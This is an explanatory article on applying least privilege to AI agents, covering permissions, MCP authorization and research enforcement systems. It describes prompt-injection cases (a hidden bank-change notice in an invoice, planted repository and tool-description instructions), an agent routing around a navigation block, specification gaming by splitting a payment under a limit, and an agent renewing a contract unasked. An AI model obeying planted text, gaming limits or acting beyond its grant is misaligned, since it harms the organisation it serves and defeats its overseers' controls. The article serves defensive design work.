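# Least privilege for AI agents: limits on resources, time and conditions as risk treatments

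## AI agents, permissions and risk treatment: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are software functions that read files, query databases, send messages or move money. Someone sets a goal, and the agent chooses and carries out the steps towards it. Each step requires a permission, such as to open a mailbox or debit an account, so anyone who wants to limit what an agent can do wrong can start with its permissions. Computer security has called this least privilege since the 1970s, meaning that a program should hold only the permissions its job requires. For an organisation that runs agents, least privilege is one way to treat a risk. The organisation could also choose not to use agents for the job, insure against part of the possible loss, or accept the risk.

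How well the old principle of least privilege fits AI agents is still an open question. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked developers, users and researchers about this, among other things, in January 2026. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that the fundamentals of cybersecurity still apply to agents but need adapting. They need adapting because of how agents work.

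### The agent loop

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding, the software that equips the model with tools. Industry usually calls this software the harness, as does OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' security staff.

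The model by itself only produces text. At the start of a task, the harness sends it the goal, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then outputs either an answer or a tool call, which is a request to run one operation with specified arguments. The harness runs the operation, appends the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, whose next output may be another call. The loop stops when the model outputs a final answer or the harness reaches its step limit.

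In an invented but ordinary case, a company's agent reads the supplier invoices in one folder each night, matches them with purchase orders (the company's records of what it ordered and at what price) and prepares payments. One night, its first tool call lists the files in the folder, the second opens a £4,200 invoice from a packaging supplier, the third looks up the purchase order quoted on the invoice, and the fourth prepares a payment. No programmer wrote that sequence. If the order number had been missing, the agent might have searched by the supplier's name, or looked through old emails if it had a mail tool. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the AI company Perplexity's response to NIST's questions, presents this lack of a prewritten sequence as the main contrast with traditional software, which mostly follows steps that its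 developers fixed in advance.

The loop also turns an agent's errors into actions. When a chatbot misreads a figure, it writes a wrong sentence, which a reader may catch. An agent uses the misread figure as an argument in its next tool call, and the result of that call feeds into the one after. Long tasks can fail in additional ways. Li and colleagues mention recovery mechanisms that replay an action. If the invoice agent crashed after making a payment, such a mechanism could cause it to pay the same invoice twice.

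An agent can make some of its worst errors without getting any facts wrong. In an example from OpenAI, an agent processing invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the processing can continue. The vendor may be on the approved list and the amount under the limit, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An employee would recognise a new commitment and ask a superior, and conventional software would stop because the action fell outside its rules. The agent may instead infer that renewal serves the task and pay for it.

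### Who may do what

Most of the vocabulary for access rules is older than AI agents. A *principal* is a user, agent or service whose requests a system checks against its rules. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the principal as the unit of accountability. If the invoice agent signs in with an accounts clerk's login, the accounting system treats the agent and the clerk as one principal, so nobody can write a rule for the agent alone or pick out its payments in the log. OpenAI therefore wants agents to have separate identities from the workforce.

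A *resource* is anything to which a system controls access, such as the invoice folder, a purchase order or a supplier's bank details. A *permission* is a rule that allows a stated operation on a stated resource, such as reading files in that folder. A *condition* is a further requirement that must be met before the permission applies, and can concern time, amount, earlier actions, context or somebody's approval. For example, "may prepare payments" is a permission, and "up to £10,000 each, between midnight and five" adds two conditions to it.

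In their survey of recent research, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish permissions from *authority*, which is the full range of resources a principal may access and effects it may produce. A *grant* is the part of that authority that a user or an organisation gives an agent for a task, together with its limits. (Saltzer and Schroeder used "grant" only as a verb, meaning to authorise.) The company's finance director can change suppliers' bank details and close accounts, but the grant to the invoice agent should include neither power.

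A *credential* is data that proves a principal's identity or rights, such as a password or digital token. A credential can easily allow more than the principal was meant to be granted. For example, if the accounting system issues only one kind of token, which gives access to every function, the agent can change bank details even though no one intended it to.

Organisations commonly write their access rules in one of two styles. *Role-based access control* attaches permissions to a function, such as accounts clerk, and assigns each principal one or more roles. An administrator can then change what all clerks may do by editing the role once. *Attribute-based access control*, as Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) defined it for US federal agencies, decides each request by checking attributes of the subject, the object, the operation and sometimes the surroundings against a policy. For example,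 a policy might let any finance department agent read any invoice less than ninety days old during the nightly run.

### One tool call, from the model to the ledger

Suppose the agent has matched the packaging invoice, and the model outputs a call to prepare a payment of £4,200. The call is only text, so nothing has happened yet. The harness reads it and builds a request to the accounting system. Either the harness or a separate credential store attaches the credential. OpenAI advises keeping credentials out of the model's context window (the text the model works from), which prevents the model from leaking them.

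The request now reaches the accounting system, or a gateway in front of it, which authenticates the request by verifying which principal sent it. The system then evaluates whether the rule allows this principal to prepare a payment of this size, to this supplier, at this hour, and lets the request through or blocks it. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, a design for networks in which no request is trusted merely because it comes from inside, assigns these last two jobs to different components. A policy engine decides, and a policy enforcement point opens or closes the path to the resource. If the request passes, the accounting system records the payment in its ledger. Either way, the outcome returns to the harness and goes into the model's text, and the loop continues. The agent may respond to a refusal by trying a different route.

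Authentication establishes who is making a request, and a second step, authorization, determines what that principal may do. A system that skips authorization treats everyone with a valid credential as entitled to everything it protects.

NIST wants checkpoints close to the resource, with a small trusted area behind them, because a checkpoint cannot apply any rule past its own position. It compares a checkpoint to airport security screening, beyond which everyone in the terminal counts as trusted. If the company checks only that the invoice agent is talking to the accounting system, the whole accounting system becomes the trusted area. A check on the payment function itself can test the amount and the payee.

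None of this helps with requests that bypass the checkpoint. The remedy is what security engineers call *complete mediation*, in which the system checks every request, even one that resembles a request it allowed a minute ago. Zhou and Zhang point out that this is hard with agents because one action can affect several tools, other agents and outside services, and each crossing from one to another needs its own decision. In their example, an assistant prepares a report from approved records. It needs one permission to read the records and another to pass them to a hosted processing service, because that discloses them to a second party. It also needs separate permissions to share the draft with a reviewing agent and to deliver the final version to someone outside.

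General-purpose tools often create gaps in controls. OpenAI warns that a shell, a tool for running arbitrary commands, can bypass higher-level controls when the agent also has unrestricted network access. An invoice agent with a shell, unrestricted network access and a usable credential could contact the accounting system directly and bypass a check in the harness. A check in the accounting system would still catch the request.

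### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a checkpoint

Companies also write rules for their agents in plain language. The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, might include "Never prepare a payment above £10,000". This is a weaker control than a limit in the accounting system, because the agent will comply most of the time but not always.

Li and colleagues explain what is wrong with this. The application marks which text comes from the operator, which from the user and which from elsewhere, but then it combines everything into one sequence of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. Only training teaches the model to give the operator's text priority, and nothing in its architecture stops it from following lower-priority text. Models also give more weight to recent text, and training for helpfulness favours the user's latest request, both of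 which weaken the operator's priority.

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports advice from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training body. They warn that if only an instruction keeps an agent from showing a user other people's records, someone will get the agent to ignore it. They recommend restricting the database query to records that user may see, so that the others never reach the model. They also recommend that the layer handling tool calls refuse any call that a rule doesn't expressly permit.

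Newer models follow the ranking of instructions better, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, but most evaluations of this use conflicts that matter little for security, such as those over capital letters or the length of an answer. Instructions can also do things that access rules cannot, such as prompting the agent to ask for help when an invoice looks odd. But a good instruction only makes forbidden attempts rarer, while a limit in the accounting system determines whether they succeed. An instruction that held on 999 nights out of 1,000 would fail about once every three years, and an attacker can keep trying.

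Li and colleagues therefore demand at least one deterministic layer, meaning conventional code that blocks prohibited actions whatever the model outputs. Examples include lists of allowed tools, rate limits on transfers and deletions, and checks on the form of a tool call's arguments. Such code can contain bugs or encode the wrong rule, but persuasion cannot change the rule as written.

### Three causes of an unwanted payment

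Very different causes can lead an agent to request a payment that nobody wanted. One is *prompt injection*, in which text in the material an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. An invoice might include, in white type on a white page, a false notice that the supplier has changed banks and a new account number. Li and colleagues describe a web page that makes a browsing agent copy the user's calendar to an attacker's server. Prompt injection works because instructions and data reach the model in a single stream, the same weakness that undermines the system prompt.

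Honest error needs no attacker. The agent reads £4,200 as £42,000, or matches an invoice with the wrong order.

The remaining cause is misaligned behaviour, in which the model pursues something other than what its owners want. NIST includes this among the risks of models that no one has tampered with, and lists deliberately planted backdoors separately. It gives the example of specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal terms of its goal but defeats the purpose. An agent scored on the number of invoices it clears might split a £15,000 invoice into two payments to keep each under the £10,000 limit.

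An access rule treats all of these alike, because it checks the request and not the reason behind it. In an example from OpenAI, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the code repository contains instructions to install unapproved software and switch off a security test. The repository's own rules block both changes. This is a strength of access rules, because nobody has to establish first whether the model fell for an attack or had a bad idea unaided.

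The rule also allows a wrong payment, whatever its cause, if it goes to a known supplier, is under the limit and falls within the permitted hours. Wrong payments caused by an attacker who knows the limit are more likely to get through than those caused by honest errors. Errors vary, so some fall outside the limits and are blocked, but the attacker will ask for an amount just under the limit, such as £9,900. A record of blocked mistakes is therefore weak evidence that the same rule would stop an attack.

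### Risk and the four ways of treating it

*Risk* is the possibility of harm, weighed by how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A *control* is any measure that changes a risk, from a lock on a door to a limit on payments. *Risk treatment* means choosing and carrying out measures to deal with a risk that someone has assessed, and *residual risk* is whatever remains afterwards. Organisations usually choose among four options, alone or in combination:

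- **Modify** the risk: make the harm less likely or less severe, for instance by capping the payments an agent can prepare.
- **Avoid** it: give up the activity, and leave invoices to people or to conventional software.
- **Share** it: place part of the loss or the responsibility with someone else, through insurance or a contract.
- **Accept** it: run the agent in full knowledge of the risk and bear the losses that come.

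Access rules belong to the first option. They let the agent keep working but reduce the harm it can do, so some residual risk always remains, and the organisation has to estimate it. OpenAI offers two measures that help with this. The *effective blast radius* is the harm still possible once the controls are in force. The *maximum completed effect* is the most consequential thing the agent can do before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. The two can differ. For example, if an agent reads customer files and drafts replies, requiring human approval before sending limits what goes out in those replies, but the agent has still read sensitive files, and their contents might leave by other routes.

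The risk from the invoice agent depends largely on whether a person must release the payments it prepares. If a clerk releases each one in the morning, the worst the agent can do overnight is draft a bad payment, though a tired clerk may still release it. If payments go out automatically, a limit of £10,000 per payment does not cap the nightly total. The agent could pay forty invoices of £10,000 each, or £400,000 in all, before anyone arrives at work, without exceeding the limit.

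## What least privilege means when the agent chooses its own steps

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers. Under one of them, least privilege, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In their first example of restricted authority, an airline reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, and a boarding clerk can also print the passenger list for his own flights. The airline may withhold that list from reservation clerks so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management.

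That rule is easy to write because the clerks' jobs don't change from hour to hour. For an AI agent, what is "necessary to complete the job" depends on the steps it picks, and those steps may be unknown when the job starts.

### Per agent, per task, per plan or per action

For the invoice agent, "least" can mean quite different things. On a *per-agent* reading, an administrator lists everything the agent might ever need. If the agent sometimes has to search old emails for a missing order number, it has access to the mailbox every night, including the many nights when no order numbers are missing.

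On a *per-task* reading, the permissions cover one assignment, such as tonight's folder of invoices. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a browser agent whose user tells it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers store code and track problems. The agent must be able to open issue 745 and write in its comment box, and it should have access to nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes creating a fresh agent for each task, giving it only the data the task requires and discarding it at the end.

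On a *per-plan* reading, the agent gets only the permissions that its proposed steps need. If it plans to match invoices by order number, it can look up orders but cannot open the mailbox. On a *per-action* reading, each permission covers a single tool call. The agent may prepare one payment of £4,200 to the packaging supplier, and then the permission lapses. Zhang and colleagues include this in their statement of the principle, which says that any extra right needed for an action should end with that action.

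The narrowest reading of least privilege isn't automatically the safest. When permissions are judged per plan or per action, they only have to be necessary for what the agent has decided to do, which may differ from what somebody wants done. An agent with a foolish plan could hold only the permissions the plan requires, each for one second, and an auditor would find none to remove. A company that issues permissions one action at a time therefore still needs a limit on the task as a whole, based on what somebody wants done.

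### Choosing a plan that fits the grant

Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege should begin when the agent chooses a plan, before anyone allocates permissions. Their formulation is short. Let *g* be the goal and *q* the lowest acceptable quality, and let Π(*g*, *q*) be the set of candidate plans that reach the goal at that quality. *A*(π) is the set of permissions that a plan π requires, and *G* is the set available under the current grant. The agent should look for a plan

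π ∈ Π(*g*, *q*) such that *A*(π) ⊆ *G*.

The plan must be good enough and require nothing outside the grant. If several plans qualify, the agent compares how much access, disclosure, running cost and user effort each involves. If none qualifies, the agent can propose a specific extension of the grant, negotiate a lesser result or ask the user to clarify the task.

Take their assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It could process them locally. Alternatively, it could retrieve a wider dataset and send it to a hosted analysis service. Suppose both plans would produce an accurate and complete report, and the grant covers only what the local plan requires:

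| Permission | Local plan | Hosted plan | In the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the approved records | Needed | Needed | Yes |
| Read the wider dataset | Not needed | Needed | No |
| Send data to the hosted service | Not needed | Needed | No |
| Share the draft with the reviewing agent | Needed | Needed | Yes |
| Send the approved report to the recipient | Needed | Needed | Yes |

The local plan satisfies the formula and the hosted plan doesn't, so the assistant should process the records locally.

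Now suppose the assistant proposes only the hosted plan, and the organisation uses a tool that works out the smallest set of permissions for whatever plan it receives. The tool will keep all five permissions, because the hosted plan needs every one of them. The task could be done without two of them, one of which lets the assistant send data to another company. The tool cannot remove these two, because the excess came from the choice of plan.

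Whoever sets the quality threshold *q* can affect which access counts as necessary. If the hosted service is slightly more accurate and someone raises *q* to match, the local plan is no longer a candidate and the wider access becomes "necessary". The formula also does not narrow a grant that is already too wide. If the grant had included the wider dataset and the hosted service, both plans would have passed, and only the comparison of exposure would have favoured the local one.

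Sometimes that comparison does not identify a best plan. One plan may need sensitive files on the company's own machines, while another sends less sensitive data to an outside firm. Zhou and Zhang propose that the planner return both plans and state their trade-offs. The people who own the data are better placed than the agent to judge which exposure is worse.

### Harmless permissions, harmful authority

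A reviewer who checks permissions one at a time can miss what they allow in combination. Suppose a personnel agent has permission to read the salary file, which it needs for the payroll report, and to write to a folder that the whole company can open, where it posts the holiday rota. Neither permission alone would let it publish everyone's pay, but the two together do. The agent therefore has the authority to publish the salaries, in the sense that it is able to, although nobody granted it permission to do so.

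Granting permissions per task helps here because payroll and the rota are separate tasks, but only if the agent carries no salary figures from one to the other. This is a good reason to discard the agent between tasks.

An agent can also exercise authority through other principals. An agent without access to the salary file may be able to question a payroll assistant that does have access. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, adds the case of an agent that approves other principals' requests for access, and so determines who can open sensitive files even if it never opens one itself.

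It is hard to work out how far such authority extends. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated the problem by asking whether a user named O'Hara could ever get access to file X. Answering that requires checking whether O'Hara has access now, whether he can change who has access, whether he can change who may make that change, and so on.

A year later, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no general method can answer such questions for every system. They modelled a system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might access, and a set of rights in each cell. A command can check whether certain rights are present and then add or delete rights, or create or destroy rows and columns. A right *leaks* if some sequence of commands could put it into a cell that did not have it before. Such a table can imitate any computer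 program, with the leak standing for the program reaching a particular final state. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will reach that state, so none can tell, for every system, whether a right will leak.

It is still possible to check a particular system despite the theorem. Harrison and colleagues gave a method for systems in which each command makes only one change, although they admitted that such systems were not very realistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected a proof about how hard this restricted case is. According to O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described another system, in the same year as Harrison and colleagues' work, that can be checked in time proportional to its size.

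The sensible response for a company with agents is to keep the system simple enough to check. An agent that cannot add rights, create new principals or edit the rules cannot change the table, so nobody has to predict how it might. But the table covers only rights, so a system could pass this test and still reveal everyone's pay. When the personnel agent copies salaries into the shared folder, people can read them there without gaining the right to read the salary file.

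### Least agency and least autonomy

The newer principle of *least agency* addresses what lists of permissions leave out. It came with a list of the main security risks of agents from OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced the list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the principle as giving an agent only the minimum autonomy it requires for safe, bounded tasks. This limits how much the agent may decide alone, as well as what it may access.

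Parisel uses *least autonomy* for a more technical idea about what agents can do in combination. One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel keeps only the links where the agents' actions are far enough apart in the organisation to matter. To measure this distance, Parisel places every resource in a tree of divisions and departments. The distance between two different resources is 2^−(2*D*+1) multiplied by a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2, where *D* is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both. In the worked example, Finance and Engineering are both inside Operations, one level below the root, so their most sensitive resources are 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22, apart. Finance and Legal meet only at the root, so the distance is 1.75 × 1/2, or 0.875.

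A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions. First, the combined scope of an agent's actions and those of every agent it can influence must stay within a set limit. Second, company policy must explicitly permit every link through which one agent can influence another. Third, no link may connect an agent that approves access with the agent that receives it, or join areas the company wants to keep separate.

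One pair of agents in Parisel's example shows how the three principles differ. A requesting agent writes evidence into a review queue, and a deciding agent reads it and issues a decision. A favourable decision gives the requesting agent access to a release. Both agents have a reach of about 0.22, well under the budget of 0.5, and policy permits the link between them. The pair still fails because the requesting agent can influence the decision that gives it access.

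If each agent needs every permission it has, least privilege gives the company no reason to change anything. Under least agency, the company would ask whether the deciding agent needs to decide alone, and it might have a person confirm each release. Under least autonomy, it would deal with the influence itself, for example by drawing the evidence from a source that the requesting agent cannot write to.

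The model has weaknesses, some of which Parisel acknowledges. It does not represent time or conditional approvals, so the pair would still fail even if the company added a person to confirm releases. The result also depends on the threshold for counting a link. In the example, the threshold is 0.21875, exactly the span of this link. At 0.22, the analysis would drop the link and give no warning, although the requesting agent would still be writing the evidence. The company and its agents are invented, so it is unknown how many useful warnings the method would produce in a real company.

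### The argument that least privilege cannot work for agents

Least privilege seems to require someone to know what a program needs, write it down and hold the program to it, and all three look doubtful for agents. Nobody knows in advance what an agent will need, and Zhang and colleagues expect fixed, hand-written policies to become inadequate quickly.

There is also no developer to write the policy. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with apps on Android phones. An app's developer knows what the app is for and selects permissions from a list that Android provides, and outsiders can check the selection against the code. An agent has only a request in ordinary language, and the next request may be different. Finally, tight rules will get in the way of useful work, since wider access often lets an agent do a task better.

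These researchers treat all this as a set of problems to solve and still favour least privilege. But anyone who accepts all three premises could reasonably conclude that the principle is a bad fit. That conclusion holds if the permissions are fixed before the agent starts, but it is much weaker if they are granted in stages.

Zhou and Zhang suggest first giving the agent permission for limited exploration. The agent uses what it learns to look for an adequate plan within that permission, and if it finds none, it makes a separate request for more. Suppose a user asks for a summary of issue 745. The agent starts with permission to read that issue and discovers that the issue depends on another one. It could summarise issue 745 and mention the dependency without new permission. If the user wants both issues in the summary, the agent requests permission to read the other issue and still has no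 access to the rest of GitLab.

An agent's exact steps are unknown in advance, but the outer limits of what it needs are much easier to predict. A summarization task, for example, should not require permission to delete a repository. For uncertain cases, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle is to deny access by default until a rule permits it. Exploration also tends to need less access than action, because an agent can often choose a plan with read access alone.

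Staging helps less when reading the data is itself harmful, as with medical records, or when the task is open-ended, such as "find out why sales fell". In these cases the exploration stage needs its own limits, which might include showing the agent the titles and dates of documents before their contents.

Exploration is also dangerous because the agent may read planted instructions before it requests anything. Zhou and Zhang therefore distinguish information that settles a choice within the grant from a decision to widen the grant. In their example, the grant lets the assistant send a report to a partner's contact, and a trusted directory identifies that contact as Alice, so the assistant may send it to her. If a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob as well, that would be a new disclosure, and someone with the authority to approve it must do so. The agent can request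 a right but cannot add one itself, which also keeps the system closer to the simple kind that people can check.

Other people can supply the policy in the developer's place. The user states the task, the organisation sets outer limits and the owners of the data can add their own. One sentence about issue 745 was enough for a very narrow policy. Changing the policy for the next request is harder. Christodorescu and colleagues consider what happens when the user who asked for the comment then wants a summary. Wiping the agent's context and starting again is secure but loses what the agent has learned. Keeping the context means working out new permissions while untrusted text is still in it. A staged grant at least makes this step explicit, and here it mostly removes access, because a summary doesn't require writing in the comment box. Someone or something must still turn each request into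 rules, which is hard when the request is vague.

Of the three premises, the strongest is that tight limits break useful work. Zhang and colleagues recall Robert Morris's three rules for computer security, which are not to own a computer, power it on or use it. Still, after a refusal, the agent may be able to continue the task by finding another adequate plan or, as they propose, asking the user to justify releasing more information. They report that their framework substantially reduced privacy risks and remained highly useful, although this was their own test of a conceptual design.

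Every extra request takes somebody's time, and people who receive too many may approve them without reading them. Zhou and Zhang would let one approval cover several tool calls that carry out the same decision, for as long as its conditions hold. This saves effort only if someone is available to approve. If an invoice agent cannot find a purchase order at two in the morning with the access it has been granted, it would have to request access to the mailbox, move on to the next invoice and leave this one for the clerk, so the packaging supplier might get its £4,200 a day late.

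## Limiting which resources an agent can reach

A grant can describe what it covers loosely or precisely. The loosest covers a whole service, such as the accounting system. Narrower grants cover one tool, one operation, one object (a particular order or supplier record) or one field or argument value. For the invoice agent, the rule at each level leaves a different harm possible:

| Level | The invoice agent's rule | Harm still possible |
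|---|---|---|
| Whole service | May use the accounting system | It changes a supplier's bank details or closes an account |
| Tool | May use the payments tool | It cancels payments that a clerk has prepared |
| Operation | May prepare payments | It prepares a payment of any amount to anyone |
| Object | May prepare payments to the packaging supplier against order 7731 | It prepares £42,000 instead of £4,200 |
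| Argument value | May prepare payments against order 7731 up to the order's value of £4,200 | It pays for boxes that never arrived |

The first three rules are almost equally useful to a thief who plants text in an invoice, because each lets the agent send money to a new payee. Many standard ways of writing access rules go no further than the third.

Administrators will not write a new rule for every invoice, so rules at the two lowest levels have to refer to other records. For example, the rule "no more than the amount on the order" works for every order, provided the agent cannot edit orders.

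Removing a function's argument is sometimes better than checking it. If the payment function takes a supplier number and looks up the bank account itself, the agent has nowhere to enter the account number from a fraudulent invoice. The agent also has no reason to read suppliers' bank details, so a limit on fields can hide them from the agent and prevent it from leaking them.

### Ways of writing the limit

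OAuth is a standard that lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing a password. The user signs in at an authorization server and approves a request, and the server issues the application a token. The token's scope is a list of short strings, such as "files:read". Each service decides what its strings mean, and most define them only by the operation they allow, so a string like "payments:write" doesn't specify a payee or an amount.

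The first of two extensions, *resource indicators* (the internet standard RFC 8707), lets the application name the service where it intends to use a token. den.dev's *Update To MCP Authorization Spec* describes the kind of threat this addresses, in which someone searches for a travel-planning server and lands on a convincing fake page. If the fake server can get a token that the real service accepts, it can use the victim's account there. When each token names its intended service, the real service can refuse tokens meant for another address. This limits where a token works but does not change which operations it permits.

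*Rich authorization requests* (RFC 9396, from 2023) replace the short string with a structured description. An application can ask for permission to make one payment, specifying the amount, the currency and the payee's account. This reaches the lowest row of the table, but only if the payment service enforces those fields.

Cloud providers usually write access rules for individual objects. An Amazon Web Services policy lists the allowed actions and the names of the resources they apply to, so it can let an agent read one storage folder and nothing else. The names may contain wildcards, and a misplaced asterisk can extend a rule meant for one folder to the whole store.

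*Data labels* attach the limit to the data themselves, so it still applies after the agent has read them. Fides, one of the systems Zhou and Zhang describe, labels data for confidentiality and integrity. A confidentiality label restricts who may receive the data, and an integrity label records whether they are trustworthy enough to influence a decision. Another system, ToolFence, checks where sensitive argument values came from. With a check like that, the accounting system could refuse any payment whose account number came from an invoice, even if the payee's name and the amount looked right.

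### What the Model Context Protocol provides

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. A company that wants agents to use its service runs an MCP server, and the agent's software connects to it as a client. The current access rules are in the protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a revision dated 28 July.

Authorization is optional under these rules. Servers that agents reach over the web should follow the specification if they use authorization. Servers that run as a local process on the user's machine should not follow it, and instead take their credentials from the machine's environment.

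For web servers, the specification builds on OAuth. The server refuses a client that has no token, and the refusal should list the scopes the client needs. The client should then request only those. If the refusal lists none, the client requests every scope in the server's published list. Under the specification, that list is meant to be minimal, but if an operator carelessly includes every scope, clients will request them all.

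The rules on resource indicators require clients to name the intended server in every token request, and require servers to reject tokens issued for any other server. They also forbid servers from passing a client's token on to another service.

If an agent later needs more access, the server refuses the call and lists the missing scopes, and the client requests a new token that includes them. The specification calls this *step-up authorization*. It resembles the staged grant that Zhou and Zhang recommend, except that scopes accumulate. Each new request combines the missing scopes with everything the client requested before, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs, and no step removes a scope. An agent that needed "files:write" once, early in a long session, will keep requesting it at every later step-up.

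Tabata (2026), writing for the Agentic AI Foundation in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, sees this as helping long-running work. Tabata also stresses that the revision's six changes to authorization introduce no fundamentally new concepts. Most of them concern which authorization server a client should trust. The core specification does not use rich authorization requests, so its limits are mostly only as fine as the scope strings that a server's operator defines. A server may choose the required scopes based on a call's arguments, which allows finer rules, but the operator has to build them.

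### Working out what a call needs

A rule about one object works only if the checkpoint can identify which object a call will access. To address this, *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to resources instead of tools, so that one rule about a calendar covers every way an agent might reach it.

An application describes its resources as a tree. In a calendar, for example, years contain months and months contain days, so permission for a year also covers its months and days. The application also defines actions, usually read, write and create. A permission pairs an action with a place in the tree, such as read access to June 2026.

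When the agent calls an operation, AC4A intercepts the call and passes the operation's name and arguments to a *permission function*. This function, which the application's developers wrote, returns the permissions the call needs. For instance, a request for all events from 1 to 31 January 2024 needs permission to read that month's events.

AC4A then subtracts the permissions the agent has from those the call needs. Suppose the call needs to read June and July 2026, and the agent may read only June. Subtracting June leaves July, so AC4A blocks the call, and its dashboard shows the user that permission for July was missing. If nothing were left, the call would go through. AC4A does this separately for each action, so permission to read June never counts as permission to change it.

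The developers also write the function that does the subtraction, and the paper's safety condition for it is too weak. Sharma and Grossman call the check sound as long as this function never returns resources outside the original need. A faulty function that always returned nothing would meet that condition, and AC4A would allow every call. For the check to be sound, the function must never drop a part of the need that no permission covers.

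Rounding causes a milder problem. If a call reads events from 1 January to 15 February, the permission function can list those 46 days or require access to both months. Requiring both months is safe at the checkpoint, but the user must then grant access to the second half of February before the call can run.

Web pages need another method, because an agent that clicks and types makes no calls with named arguments. A configuration file records the resources that each part of a page shows or changes. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A places a dark box over every part the agent lacks permission for. Parts the file does not mention stay visible, so a forgotten entry exposes data. Sharma and Grossman wrote a working file for Microsoft's Outlook Calendar without Microsoft's help, but a redesign of the page could break the file.

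The evaluation of AC4A consists of two case studies, both using the model GPT-5.4-mini. One protects the history of a tic-tac-toe game. In the other, the agent books a flight using a calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. The agent had permission to read June 2026 in the calendar and could do so, but AC4A blocked it from reading July and from adding an event on 29 June. The agent could search for flights but could not book flight DL 1847 until the user allowed that booking, and it then needed another permission to read the credit card. AC4A enforced the same permissions whether the agent used API calls or web pages.

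These cases show that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often it would block legitimate work or miss a harmful call in daily use. Sharma and Grossman report no success rates, comparisons with other systems or measurements of delay. AC4A also does not fully cover the table's last row. It could restrict the invoice agent to one supplier and one order, but it has no conditions on amounts, so a $200 limit on purchases would need its own entry in the resource tree.

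### Checking the web request or confining the server

Covering a button doesn't stop an agent that can do the same thing another way. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) blocked a browser agent from navigating directly to the site Hacker News, but it got there by searching for the site and clicking on the result. Their system therefore ignores clicks and checks the HTTP requests that the browser sends to a website. For example, adding a login key to a GitLab account produces the same recognisable request whatever the agent clicks.

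ceLLMate needs an *agent sitemap* to interpret requests. This is a list that matches each kind of request with an action, such as viewing a cart or placing an order. Meng and colleagues expect websites to publish these lists, but wrote GitLab's themselves. A language model selects policies for the task from a prepared set, the user confirms them, and a browser extension enforces them. A policy can include an argument value, such as a $50 maximum for an order.

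In Meng and colleagues' main security test of ceLLMate, the agent's task was to comment on a GitLab issue or upvote it. The existing benchmark's attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time even against the weakest model they tried, so they made the attack stronger by replacing the agent with scripts that directly attempted 12 of the benchmark's attack goals, including deleting projects and stealing access tokens. ceLLMate blocked all 12. It made pages take 7.25% to 15% longer to load, depending on the length of the sitemap.

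All 12 attacks needed actions that the policy forbade, so this result shows that the extension enforces its policies, but it does not estimate how many real attacks the policies would cover. The benchmark also contains attacks on the discussion site Reddit, most of which aim to post phishing or harassment. Meng and colleagues left these out because posting a comment is permitted there, and ceLLMate does not check a comment's content.

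Choosing the policies was more error-prone than enforcing them. Three models selected the right set for 94% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of website. For shopping tasks that needed a specific value, such as a price limit, they got both the policies and the value right in 81% to 97% of 32 cases.

Local MCP servers run with the user's own privileges, and the protocol's authorization rules do not apply to them, so their access must be checked elsewhere. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) places each server in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own view of files and network. A manifest declares the kinds of access the server needs, such as reading files or contacting the internet. When the server starts, the user narrows these to particular folders and addresses, and the container blocks everything else.

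Bühler and colleagues tested a server that posed as a harmless connector to Google Maps but secretly replaced Google's address with an attacker's. The attack failed because the server ran in a container that let it contact only Google's address. Across 14 malicious servers from two public collections, they count nine attacks as blocked. The container added an average of 0.6 milliseconds per operation on a Mac and less on Linux, and delayed startup by up to about 400 milliseconds.

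The attacks that got through used the servers' legitimate access. One server's description of its clock tool contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to another wallet, which the agent could do through a second, benign server. Another server needed database access to function, and a flaw in it let attackers tamper with database queries.

Bühler and colleagues also generated manifests automatically for 296 popular servers. They report 80.9% accuracy, but that figure is based on only 17 acceptances and 4 rejections from server maintainers. They had asked the maintainers of 96 servers to check the results, and 74% did not respond. A comparison with manifests that two of the researchers wrote by hand for 48 servers is better evidence. The generated and handwritten manifests agreed on 787 of 816 entries.

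| | AC4A | ceLLMate | AgentBound |
|---|---|---|---|
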